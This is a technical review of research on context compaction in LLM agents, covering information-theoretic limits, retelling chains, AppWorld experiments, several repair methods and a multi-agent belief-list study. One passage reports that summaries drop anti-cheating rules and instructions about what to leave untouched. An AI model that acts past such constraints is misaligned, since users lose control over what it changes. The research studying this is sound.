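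Real summaries meet the conditions only roughly. Suppose the summary's prediction of the next reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and its probability for any set of next summaries by at most $\delta$. Let $S$ be the difference between the best and worst total reward still possible. Each remaining step then adds at most $\varepsilon+\delta S$ to the error in the agent's estimate of what an action is worth. The agent may overrate one action and underrate another, so over $T$ steps

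$$\text{loss of reward}\le 2T(\varepsilon+\delta S).$$

With exact reward predictions and $\delta=0.01$, the agent loses at most 0.2 points on a ten-step task worth one point. If the summary leaves out the tank's rate, $\delta$ rises to 0.5, because "55 litres" is certain given the history but has only a 50% chance given the summary. The bound is then 10 points, ten times what the task is worth, so it doesn't usefully limit the loss.

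### Writing before anyone has asked the question

These conditions assume the reward is known, but an agent that compacts its history often doesn't know what the user will ask next. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) compare this to a problem in which one person sees the history and sends a single message to another, who then receives a question and must answer it without writing back. They prove that, for a given set of questions and error rate, the shortest sufficient summary is exactly as long as the shortest sufficient message.

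A summary may need to be much longer if the summariser doesn't know which question the user will ask. Suppose the history records the positions of 1,000 switches, each on or off independently of the others. If the summariser knows which switch the user will ask about, one bit is enough. If not, a summary that always gives the right answer needs 1,000 bits. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) equates the extra information needed with the amount of information in the question itself, which is only about 10 bits here. That is far too low, because the summary has to contain the position of every switch.

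Tirmazi and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Anthropic's compaction service. They put 15,000 items in its context and told it that its output would be used only to check whether particular items were on the list. Answers based on the compacted text were about as accurate as random guessing. A Bloom filter, a data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports one that isn't there, made far fewer errors at the same size. A control experiment showed that the compaction had caused the loss. A list of 15,000 arbitrary items is about as hard to summarize in prose as any test could be, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary tasks, where much of the history is redundant.

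Rate-distortion theory deals with what a summary of limited length should keep. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, give a compact account of it. The *rate* is the amount of information about the original that gets through, and the *distortion* is a number for how bad it is to use the shortened version in place of the original. The distortion-rate function gives the lowest average distortion possible at each rate:

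$$D(R)=\min_{p(\hat x\mid x)}\ \mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat x)]\quad\text{such that}\quad I(X;\hat X)\le R.$$

Here $x$ is the original, $\hat x$ the shortened version, $d$ the distortion and $I$ the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another.

The choice of $d$ determines which information the summary keeps. Suppose a tank holds either 50 or 60 litres and is either filling or draining at 5 litres a step, with all four combinations equally likely. The summary has room for one bit, so it can record the level or the direction, but not both.

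| What the bit records | Average error about the level now | Average error about the level six steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 litres | 30 litres |
| Direction | 5 litres | 5 litres |

A summary should record a quantity's current level if readers need to know the present state, and its direction of change if they need to predict what comes next. The instruction "summarise this" doesn't specify whether a language model should minimise error about the present or about the future. A summary written to describe the present will leave out the rate of change, even if the description is accurate.

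### Why rewriting can't restore a lost fact

Suppose $Y$ is a fact that only the history $H$ contains, such as the order in which two managers approved a payment. An agent writes a summary $Z_1$ from the history and later a second summary $Z_2$ from the first. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(Y;Z_2)\le I(Y;Z_1)\le I(Y;H).$$

If two different histories led to the same first summary, whoever rewrites that summary can't tell from it which history occurred. A model may still guess the missing fact correctly, and the new summary won't show that it was a guess.

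A fresh observation gets around this limit because it comes from the environment, not the summary. If the agent reads the gauge again and sees 55 litres, it can work out the rate by comparing that reading with the 50 litres in the summary. But the gauge can't show who approved a payment first, so for facts of that kind the agent needs a stored copy of the history. In a small test by Colaco and Lahjouji, a model with 1.5 billion parameters read a document in pieces. The document contained twelve facts, and the model recalled about 95% of them when it could search an archive of the pieces. When it repeatedly replaced its memory with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56%, and did worst when it summarised most often.

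*ConCise* (2026) describes a system that answers questions over several rounds of document search. It uses the data-processing inequality to argue that early facts decay with every rewrite, so the system adds each round's conclusions to a list and never rewrites them. But the inequality shows only that rewriting can't add information about the original. Copying a text word for word loses nothing, so experiments are needed to measure how much language models lose in each rewrite.

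### Notes passed down through eight lives

The best experiment on repeated summarising separates the effect of one round from that of many. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player must set two dials as a pair of lamps indicates and press two buttons in the right order within a few moves. The starting position changes from one life to the next, so a player can't succeed by repeating an earlier solution. Each game has a designer's note that states all its rules in at most 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and 0.6% without it. An agent's own note can therefore be checked against a known list of facts, and lack of space can't explain a bad note.

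The main comparison was between a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history, and a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain passed on a 300-character note based on the previous note and its own life. All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight lives, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four.

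A chain of agents did as well as the single agent when each member received the complete record, so changing agents did not cause the loss. In another version, each player still received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the records of all earlier lives. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest, so most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. The share of a game's facts in the notes of gpt-6.1-sol, one of the models, rose from 24% to 47%, which means its notes still left out more than half of the facts even when it could read the full record.

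Some of the facts are rules about order and quantity, which a single life may not reveal. After one life, a writer can't know that an unremarkable detail, such as a tank reading of 45 litres, will become evidence when combined with a detail from another life, so the writer leaves it out. Liu asked the writers to record evidence, to revise the inherited note, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but none of these instructions made much difference. Longer notes did help, because they carried raw observations forward.

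Liu recommends writing each summary from the full record. Most commercial agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, instead build each summary on the last one to save time and money. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that Claude Fable 5 would need about 26 minutes and \$13 to summarize a history of 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in 100,000. However, they assume the agent writes a new summary for every user request. An agent that went back to the record only when its context was full would spend this time and money far less often, at least until the record became too long to read in one go.

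A chain of learners can keep accumulating knowledge even when the notes they pass on are imperfect. Prystawski and colleagues modelled chains in which each learner makes one new observation and passes its beliefs to the next through the best possible channel of a given capacity. In their main task, below about 7 bits the learners did worse than a learner starting afresh, because the message misled them. At somewhat higher capacities, learning often levelled off after several generations. Above about 10 bits, learning was nearly as good as with perfect communication. These thresholds apply to one small task and don't translate into characters of prose, but they show that a small change in a note's capacity can determine whether knowledge accumulates.

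### The telephone game

Liu's agents gained new experience in every life. Retelling experiments add no new information, so every change in the text comes from the retelling. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave 20 texts written by people to six models. In each chain, a model rephrased the text, took inspiration from it or continued it, and passed the result on, for 50 steps. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a line for each property, $\text{final}=I+s\cdot\text{initial}$. If $s$ is between 0 and 1, repeating the process pulls every text towards the value $I/(1-s)$. They call this value an attractor and define its strength as $1-s$.

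For example, if $I$ is 400 characters and $s$ is 0.2, a text of 100 characters ends at 420 and a text of 1,000 characters at 600. Both move towards 500. Texts of very different lengths end up with similar lengths, so the final text carries little information about the original's length. The pull was strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. A single step was also a poor guide to the end of the chain. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

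These are properties of style, and a text can keep its tone and length while its facts change. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured changes in the facts in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They took 150 documents from each of three collections and had models with seven or eight billion parameters translate them from English into another language and back, 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged what share of the claims in each version the original supported. This score doesn't count omissions, so it understates the loss.

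French preserved the facts best and Thai worst. For Llama-3.1-8B on news articles, the score's average slope was −0.004 per round for French and −0.018 for Thai. The steepest slope in the study was −0.040. That can't be the average over all 100 rounds, because the score would have to fall by 4 and it can't exceed 1, so the slopes are useful only for ranking the languages. Chains that went through both French and Thai, with a randomly chosen model at each step, better show when the facts were lost. Nearly all the loss happened in the first ten rounds, with only 6.3% of the claims still supported by round 10 and 4% by round 100.

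One of the Thai chains began with a text about a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds, a bus was fined \$50,000. After 100, a small car received \$50,000 in compensation because a rock had collided with it. The figure stayed the same while its meaning changed from the car's value to a fine and then to compensation. A check for the figure alone would have caught only the change of currency.

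A text can stop getting worse after a few retellings. When Mohamed and colleagues set the randomness of the model's output close to zero, factual accuracy in French fell slightly over the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at the highest setting it kept falling. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar examples of French translation chains that settled early or alternated between nearly identical versions. Once a chain settles, the model keeps reproducing the text, including any errors from the first few rounds. An agent's running summary is less likely to settle, because the agent adds new material with each rewrite.

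How much a message changes also depends on the agents' instructions. An earlier study found that chains of 15 agents passed messages on with little distortion, but it had told the agents to be as accurate as possible. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulated societies of language models, repeated the experiment without that instruction, and the messages moved away from the original significantly faster. The audit also reports no statistically significant difference between agents with no instruction and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible, but this is weak evidence that the two groups distort messages equally. The estimated difference between them was 0.044, four times the significant difference of 0.011 between agents with no instruction and agents told to be accurate, but it was too uncertain to rule out chance ($P=0.079$).

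Mohamed and colleagues likewise found that stricter translation instructions preserved more facts. Liu found that instructions hardly helped, but on a different task. A translator has every fact on the page and can be told to keep them all. Liu's writers often had only part of the evidence for a rule, and instructions can't make writers pass on a rule they haven't worked out.

### When the shorter text is better

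A short summary can serve an agent better than its full history, although the evidence above suggests keeping the full history whenever possible. The strongest evidence for using a summary comes from *State Design Matters*, in which Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) gave open models either the history of a game or a running summary of at most 25 tokens. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves disks between three pegs, nearly all the models did better with the summary. Llama3.3-70B's score rose from 0.66 to 1.00, where 1 means the model always completed the puzzle, and Qwen3-VL-32B's rose from 0.81 to 0.98.

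This is consistent with the theory. The best next move in the Tower of Hanoi depends only on where the disks are now, which the model sees at every step. The current position is therefore a sufficient summary, and a record of earlier moves only adds text that can lead the model to make mistakes.

Wong and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit the models lost by writing imperfect summaries. In a separate run, they replaced the model's summary with the correct position and goal, taken from the simulator.

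| Tower of Hanoi score | Full history | Model's own summary | Correct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

A perfect short text raised DeepSeek-R1-14B's score by 0.22 points, but errors in the model's own summaries reduced that gain by 0.08 points. LLaVA-Phi3, a very small model, couldn't use even a correct summary.

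The results were mixed in Messenger, where the player has to collect and deliver a message while avoiding an enemy. DeepSeek-R1-14B went from 0.53 to a perfect score, apparently because the summary stopped it from walking back and forth. Other models got worse. One summary mentioned a nearby scientist, ship and robot but left out their distances. In a BabyAI task that involves opening doors, Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 0.80 to 0.40, although with ten runs per condition this could be chance. Some BabyAI summaries also started the state drift by wrongly recording that the agent had picked up an object, and the agent then stopped too early.

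Summaries may also work better in this experiment than they would under ordinary compaction. The paper's formula builds each summary from the previous one and the latest step, but according to the description of the costs, the summariser also reads the full history. If it does, the models were doing what Liu recommends, and the results don't show how well a summary of summaries would work.

Whether to summarise therefore depends on whether the summary would omit or distort more than the model would miss or misread in a long history. A summary should work better when the current observation already shows most of what matters and the history is mostly repetition, especially if the model handles long texts badly. The full history should work better when the outcome depends on rates or on the order of events, when the evidence for a rule is spread over many steps, or when nobody knows yet what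 the agent will have to answer. An agent can also combine the two by working from a short summary and searching the stored history when the summary can't answer a question. This works only if the agent notices that something is missing, and a summary such as "The tank is half full" doesn't indicate that anything is.

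## Agents on AppWorld whose history is replaced by a summary

AppWorld is a benchmark in which an agent does everyday chores, such as texting a friend a list of films, by calling the APIs of simulated apps. The apps keep their data throughout a task, so an agent that has lost a fact can usually recover it by repeating a call. If the agent still does worse with a summary than with its full history, missing facts can't be the only reason. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses AppWorld to look for the other reasons.

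### Compaction as a repeated step

Let $z_t$ be the text the agent acts from at step $t$, $a_t$ its action, $o_t$ the reply from the apps, and $B$ the budget in tokens. The software first appends the new step to the text, giving $\bar z_{t+1}=z_t\oplus(a_t,o_t)$, and then checks the length:

$$z_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\bar z_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}|\le B,\\ C(\bar z_{t+1};B) & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}|> B.\end{cases}$$

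Here $C$ is the compressor, usually a language model. After the first compaction, its input is its last summary plus the steps taken since. In these experiments, the task instruction and the latest turn (one action and the reply to it) stay in the context word for word. The summary is the agent's only record of earlier turns.

Min and colleagues compared replacing the history with a summary to a cruder method that drops the oldest turns until the rest fits. They ran 147 tasks with MiniMax-M3, a model from June 2026, as both agent and compressor. The compaction software came from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework.

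Keeping only the latest turns worked as well as summarising, or slightly better, with budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summarising did better only at the tightest budget, below 4,000 tokens, where agents completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with the latest turns alone. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

Summaries did not do best at every budget, even though they keep something from the entire run, so lost facts do not seem to be the whole problem. Min and colleagues suggest that an agent can tell where it is in the task from the latest turns in their original order. A summary replaces that sequence with a list of achievements and plans.

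The near-tie does not hold on hard tasks, however. Min and colleagues also report success rates on a separate test set of 168 tasks, with a budget of 4,096 tokens:

| Tasks | Full history | Latest turns only | OpenClaw summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.6% | 92.1% | 87.7% |
| Medium | 87.5% | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| Hard | 75.4% | 33.3% | 60.3% |

Looking facts up again takes steps, and each run was limited to 50. Agents with only the latest turns needed far more steps on medium and hard tasks, so an agent can fail a task even when it could in principle look up the fact it lost. The results also depend on the model. Kimi-K2.7-Code completed 82.7% of the test tasks with the full history, 58.3% with only the latest turns, and 46.1% with OpenClaw's summaries.

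Summaries also made success less consistent. The share of test tasks that MiniMax-M3 solved in only one of two runs rose from 16.6% with the full history to 23.8% with summaries.

### Failing to notice that the task is finished

To find out what the agents were getting wrong, Min and colleagues went back to the last decision of runs that had included a compaction. They gave the agent three versions of its past and sampled ten next actions from each. These are the results with a budget of 2,000 tokens:

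| The agent's record of the run | Ended the task | Ended it in the required form |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 66.6% | 60.6% |
| Latest turns only | 77.2% | 68.1% |
| Summary | 44.6% | 37.3% |

The three versions of the history describe the same moment of the same run, so differences between tasks can't explain the result. The amount of information can't explain it either, because agents with only the latest turns stopped more often than agents with the full history. The gap was widest on tasks that require no answer, where agents with a summary tended to keep working or to submit an answer anyway.

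The description of this test doesn't limit it to successful runs. In some of the samples, carrying on may have been the right decision.

### How much a summary changes the next action

The next experiment covered every decision between one compaction and the next. Min and colleagues sampled 24 next actions from the agent with its full history and 24 from the agent with a shortened one. They compared the two sets using the total variation distance,

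$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|,$$

where $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the shares of samples in which the agent chose action $a$. The distance is 0 if the agent chooses every action equally often in both conditions, and 1 if the two sets have no action in common. Two samples of 24 differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers corrected for this.

In the shortened histories, an older summary stood in for the early part of the run. The steps since that summary appeared in one of three forms:

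| Steps since the older summary | Distance from full-history behaviour |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word | 0.149 |
| Absorbed into an updated summary | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

Relying on the older summary shifts the agent's behaviour by 0.149. Leaving out the newer steps adds another 0.140, while summarising them adds 0.084. By this measure, a summary loses about 60% of the influence that the newest steps should have on the agent's next action. Some of these shifts may be harmless, since an agent can often make two calls in either order.

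### Restarting from the same point

A changed action is a problem only if it leads to worse results, so Min and colleagues returned AppWorld to its exact state at each of 590 compactions. They then let the agent continue for up to five actions with either the original text of the recent steps or the new summary. They repeated each continuation three or five times.

With the summary, the agent's first action caused 0.108 more errors per continuation, or about one extra error in every nine continuations. Repeated calls rose by 0.031 at the first action and by more at the second. Both effects stayed above zero for all five actions. The agent behaves as a person might after losing their place in a procedure. It tries a step that doesn't fit the current situation, gets an error, and repeats work it has already done.

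Min and colleagues say they couldn't fully separate three possible causes. The summary may have omitted something, it may have misdescribed the agent's progress, or the agent may have failed to use information that the summary contained. Replacing the model's summary with a correct one from the simulator, as Wong and colleagues did in the Tower of Hanoi, would help isolate the third cause.

The restarts also stop too early to show whether a compaction makes the agent fail the task. To test this, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, restarted agents at each of 197 compactions and ran them to the end of the task, nine times with the summary and nine times without it. They switched off all later compactions to isolate the effect of the one being tested.

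These separate effects add up to the total loss. Let $V_k$ be the average success rate if the software compacts normally $k$ times and then never again. With at most $K$ compactions in a run,

$$V_0-V_K=(V_0-V_1)+(V_1-V_2)+\dots+(V_{K-1}-V_K).$$

The left side is the total effect of compaction. Each bracket on the right is the average effect of one compaction, which the restarts estimate.

Most compactions did little damage. The agent needed more steps after 151 of the 197 compactions, but it needed more than five extra steps after only 12. Eleven compactions lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Smaller drops are hard to interpret, because a difference of one success in nine runs can easily be luck.

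The first study found that compaction did more harm on longer tasks and attributed this to an accumulating effect. The restarts suggest instead that each compaction has a small chance of doing serious harm, and that longer tasks suffer more because they include more compactions.

### Ten summaries of the same text

Some of the inconsistency may come from the summaries. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise the same text ten times with the same instructions. The standard deviation of the summaries' length was 20% to 34% of the average length when the input was 4,000 tokens, and 43% to 172% when it was 96,000 tokens.

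The content also varied more. Cim and colleagues converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed the cosine similarity between summaries, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average fell from 0.65–0.83 at 4,000 tokens to 0.47–0.62 at 96,000. An agent's knowledge after compaction therefore depends partly on chance. However, the texts were encyclopedia passages and long conversations, and a similarity score can't show whether two summaries disagree about a fact that matters.

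When the input became 48 times longer, the average summary became only about three times longer. Cim and colleagues also conclude that models largely ignore instructions about length, but their figures for gpt-oss-120B don't fit this. For one collection of 96,000-token inputs, its summaries were 0.79% of the input's length when the researchers asked for a concise summary and 4.16% when they asked for a very detailed one.

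Splitting the history into blocks and summarising each separately preserved more of the information needed to answer questions, but the result was longer, so compaction freed less space.

### Compaction at larger sizes

The AppWorld experiments force compaction after a few thousand tokens, whereas commercial agents often have room for hundreds of thousands. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from early 2026 on long programming and research tasks, with compaction thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine learning papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

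Losing the history does less harm in these tasks because the agent's work stays on disk, where the agent can read it again. Rules that appear only in the conversation are easier to lose. In one benchmark, the opening message contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them and the tenth omitted 1.93. Part of this rise may reflect the mix of models, since later summaries come only from the runs that were summarized most often. The summaries omitted these rules even though the instructions were to include constraints that should persist.

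AppWorld can't show whether summaries lose the user's instructions, because the original instruction always stays in the context. In real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a dropped requirement from the half-finished program, but it can't tell by looking at a file that it was told not to touch it.

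### Rewriting the instructions for the summary

Min and colleagues' first repair, TRACE, changes only the compressor's instructions. The researchers chose 12 compactions that had led to errors and had the compressor write three summaries for each. They restarted the agent from each summary and from the original text, and compared the number of errors and repeated calls. They gave a language model the best and worst summary from each compaction, along with the agent's own instructions, and it proposed five new sets of instructions for the compressor. They ran the agent twice on each development task and kept the set with which it solved the most tasks both times.

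On the test set, TRACE raised MiniMax-M3's success rate from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% with the full history. The same instructions raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's success rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% with the full history.

The chosen instructions help explain the large gain. They require the list of next steps to end with the call that closes the task, which addresses the stopping problem. They also include facts about AppWorld, such as which app holds the user's contacts and that calls to an account need an access token. Some of the improvement may come from these facts, which would not carry over to other environments.

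The follow-up study used the longer restarts to choose which summaries to learn from, and revised the instructions section by section. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this raised success on AppWorld from 78.6% to 84.7%, about the same as the 84.1% with the full history. On a simulated retail service desk, success with the new instructions was 80.8%, five percentage points lower than with the full history. Compaction saved little computation on AppWorld, because writing the summaries used about as many tokens as the shorter context saved.

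### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

A compressor has to predict what the agent will need. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the guesswork by letting the agent keep working from its original context while the compressor writes the summary. The agent usually takes two to four more steps before the summary is ready. A judge, which is another call to a language model, then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If not, the system repairs the summary before the agent uses it.

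In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent searching for a person has three candidates. Tom is partly verified, and Declan and Brian are still unchecked. The summary mentions only Declan and Brian. Under ordinary compaction, the agent then investigates Declan and never returns to Tom, who is the right answer. With Slipstream, the agent would still be verifying Tom while the compressor worked, so the judge could detect that Tom was missing from the summary. About 90% of the failures they examined were omissions like this one.

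The check works only if errors show up quickly. On web searches, 97% of the errors that compaction caused first appeared in the next step. On programming tasks, 60% did, and 88% appeared within three steps. The judge misses an omitted fact if the agent doesn't need it until twenty steps later.

Slipstream improved accuracy in all twelve combinations of model, task and budget, by between 1.3 and 8.8 points. When Chen and colleagues kept the parallel execution but removed the judge, accuracy on programming tasks stayed close to that of ordinary compaction, so the gain came from the judge's check. A judge with only two billion parameters preserved most of the gain. The agents were fairly small, with 9 and 36 billion parameters, and none of these tests used AppWorld.

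### Removing entries that have no source

Summaries can also contain too much. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 sets of compaction instructions from widely used agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps. The compressor has to infer these, and the agent can't tell those inferences from facts that an app returned.

Min and Chen used a small decision model to check whether each of 26,881 entries in OpenClaw's AppWorld summaries had a source in the apps' replies or the previous summary. The model found no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers, compared with 67.7% of to-do list items. It tends to miss sources, so the true shares are probably lower.

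In one task, the user wants a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log records each habit as yes or no, so the agent should change the meditation answer to no. The compressor recorded a decision to leave meditation out. The agent then deleted the line and failed in two of three runs.

The repair, source-judged compaction, deletes every entry without a source and leaves the rest unchanged. It does this at every compaction, because the compressor keeps producing unsupported entries. In the habit-log task, the agent went back to the user's original words and succeeded in all three runs. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs.

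| Benchmark and model | OpenClaw summary | After removing unsourced entries | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4% | 62.5% | 73.8% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

The gains are better supported than the explanation for them. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them, the action that caused the failure followed an entry in the summary. But an agent working from a summary will also act on its entries in successful runs, and Min and Chen don't report how often this happens. They also found that entries without a source were correct almost as often as the others (90.6% against 92.2%), so most of the deleted entries were true. Deleting them is safe here largely because the agent can still see the user's instruction and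 work out its next steps again.

### Training agents through compaction

The repairs so far leave the agent's model unchanged. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) instead train one model to act and to write its own summaries. They first kept the same agent and changed only the model that summarised for it. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on the summariser.

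During training, the model works on a task, summarises whenever its context is nearly full, and receives a reward at the end if the task is solved. Reinforcement learning then makes the choices that led to success more likely, including the wording of the summaries. A summary written early in a run receives less of the credit, because many later actions also affected the outcome.

Training raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 59.8% to 66.4% on 200 of the bug-fixing tasks, and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. When Li and colleagues trained the model on compacted runs but gave the summaries no credit, it scored 64.5% and 21.7%. Most of the gain on bug fixing came from practice at working from summaries, and most of that on the command-line tasks came from learning to write them. The summaries also grew longer and more detailed during training.

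A reward at the end of a long run says little about any one summary. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal, which is how far the summary changes the agent's behaviour. Let $h$ be the context before compaction, $\tilde h$ the context after it, and $\pi$ the model's probabilities for its next token. The agent continues from $\tilde h$, and the method then compares the two sets of probabilities at each token it writes:

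$$D=\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde h,s_j)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h,s_j)\big).$$

Here $s_j$ is everything that happened between the compaction and token $j$, and KL is the relative entropy that Boyen and Koller used for belief states. $D$ is large when the agent is likely to do something after compaction that it would rarely have done with the longer context. Training rewards summaries with a small $D$ and also pushes the agent's later actions towards those it would have taken with that context.

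Rewarding the summaries and correcting the later actions raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, from 58.2% to 62.8% on a web research benchmark and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with training on the final reward alone. Rewarding the summaries without correcting the later actions lowered accuracy on web research to 56.7%, so a good summary was of limited use to an agent that hadn't learned to work from one. This supports the third cause that the AppWorld experiments left open.

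### What each repair treats as the truth

Every repair needs a standard for telling a good summary from a bad one, and only some of these standards involve the true state.

| Repair | A summary is good if | Errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | it causes no extra errors or repeated calls | wrong values that the apps accept |
| Slipstream | it supports the agent's next steps with the old context | mistakes already in the agent's plan |
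| Source-judged compaction | each entry has a source in a reply or the last summary | outdated values and wrong conclusions |
| CompactionRL | the agent goes on to complete the task | errors that did not affect the result |
| RECAP | the agent acts as it would have with the old context | mistakes the agent would have made anyway |

Slipstream and RECAP use the agent's behaviour before compaction as their standard. That behaviour can be wrong. In the stopping experiment, agents with their full history ended the task less often than agents with only the latest turns. After the first compaction, the old context includes a summary, which source-judged compaction treats as a source. A false entry that the judge misses once will therefore have support at the next compaction.

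Suppose an agent at a service desk reads that an order is pending. The customer then cancels it without the agent seeing, and the next summary still describes the order as pending. Source-judged compaction keeps the entry because a real reply supports it. Slipstream and RECAP accept it because the agent believed the same thing before compaction. TRACE would count an error only if the system refused the agent's next action on the order, and only while the researchers are choosing the instructions. CompactionRL could penalise the mistake during training if the task failed, but nothing checks the order once the agent is in use. The agent could find the cancellation with one call to look up the order again, but none of the five repairs requires it to do so.

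## A bomb-disposal team that keeps written beliefs

Another remedy is to have the agent keep a separate list of its beliefs about the environment and rewrite the list after every observation. *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with this method, using a team of agents that each saw only part of the environment.

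### The game

Three agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie search five rooms for five bombs. Each bomb has a hidden sequence of one to three colours, and the team defuses it by applying wire cutters of those colours in the right order. Each agent carries cutters in two of the three colours, so a bomb that uses all three takes at least two agents. The five sequences have nine steps in total, worth 10 points each, so the maximum score is 90. A run lasts at most 30 rounds.

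In each round, an agent can move to an adjacent room, inspect a bomb or use a cutter, and it can send a message to both teammates. It sees the contents of its own room, the score and its teammates' locations, but not what they do or find. If Alpha inspects a bomb and finds that the bomb's sequence is red then green, the others find out only if Alpha tells them.

The agents ran on March 2023 versions of either GPT-4 or the older model behind ChatGPT. An agent's context held only the rules and the previous two rounds. By round 6, it no longer included what the agent had read in round 3, unless someone had repeated it since.

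### Bombs that did not exist

Agents sometimes broke the rules by trying to move between rooms with no hallway connecting them or to use cutters they didn't carry, although the map and the list of tools were in the prompt throughout. Other mistakes were allowed by the rules but reflected false beliefs about the game. Agents went looking for bombs that the team had already defused, stated the sequences of bombs they had not inspected, and made plans about bombs that did not exist.

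Such errors could also reach teammates. In one run, Alpha announced a move to Room 8, which it couldn't reach from where it was. The move failed, but the others had already received the message. They could have noticed the error, because they could see Alpha's actual location.

Li and colleagues give examples of these false beliefs but no counts, so their frequency is unknown.

### What the list changed

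The belief list has entries for the round, the score, everyone's location, the hallways, the bombs and the tools. A bomb's sequence starts as "Unknown". After inspecting the bomb, the agent replaces this with the colours, which stay on the list until the agent changes them. The agents received a starting list but no rules for updating it.

| Team | Score | Rounds | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
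| Random actions | 38 | 30.0 | – |
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with belief list | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Trained reinforcement learner | 90 | 11.0 | – |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | – |

With the list, GPT-4 was nearly as fast as a reinforcement learner trained for 45 million steps. The central planner is a less useful comparison. It directs all three agents and sorts the bombs by distance before anyone moves, so it never has to search for them. Part of the gap between GPT-4's 12.3 rounds and the planner's 6.0 therefore comes from searching, which better notes can't eliminate.

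Each condition had only three runs, but the difference in speed is probably real. Runs were capped at 30 rounds, so the average of 28.3 without the list means that even the fastest of those runs took at least 25. With the list, the slowest run took about 15, judging by the reported spread. If the list made no difference, the three runs with it would be the three fastest about one time in twenty, and a gap this wide would be rarer still. But three runs are too few to estimate the effect's size on other layouts.

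There is less evidence that the list reduced false beliefs. Li and colleagues cite the fall in invalid actions, from 28.2% to 13.9%, as support. But an invalid action is one that breaks the rules, and they describe searching for a defused bomb as valid. An agent with many false entries on its list could still choose only valid actions.

### How much of the gain was restored memory?

The list preserved facts from more than two rounds earlier and repeated the map, the tools and the permitted actions near the point where the model had to choose. It also made the model describe the situation before acting.

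The reminders probably explain much of the fall in invalid actions. An agent that tried to use a cutter it didn't carry still had the list of tools in its prompt. Li and colleagues also credit the written beliefs with bringing such details back to the model's attention. The entries about bombs more likely explain the time saved. Without them, an agent that leaves a bomb to fetch a teammate with the right cutter may have forgotten the sequence when it returns.

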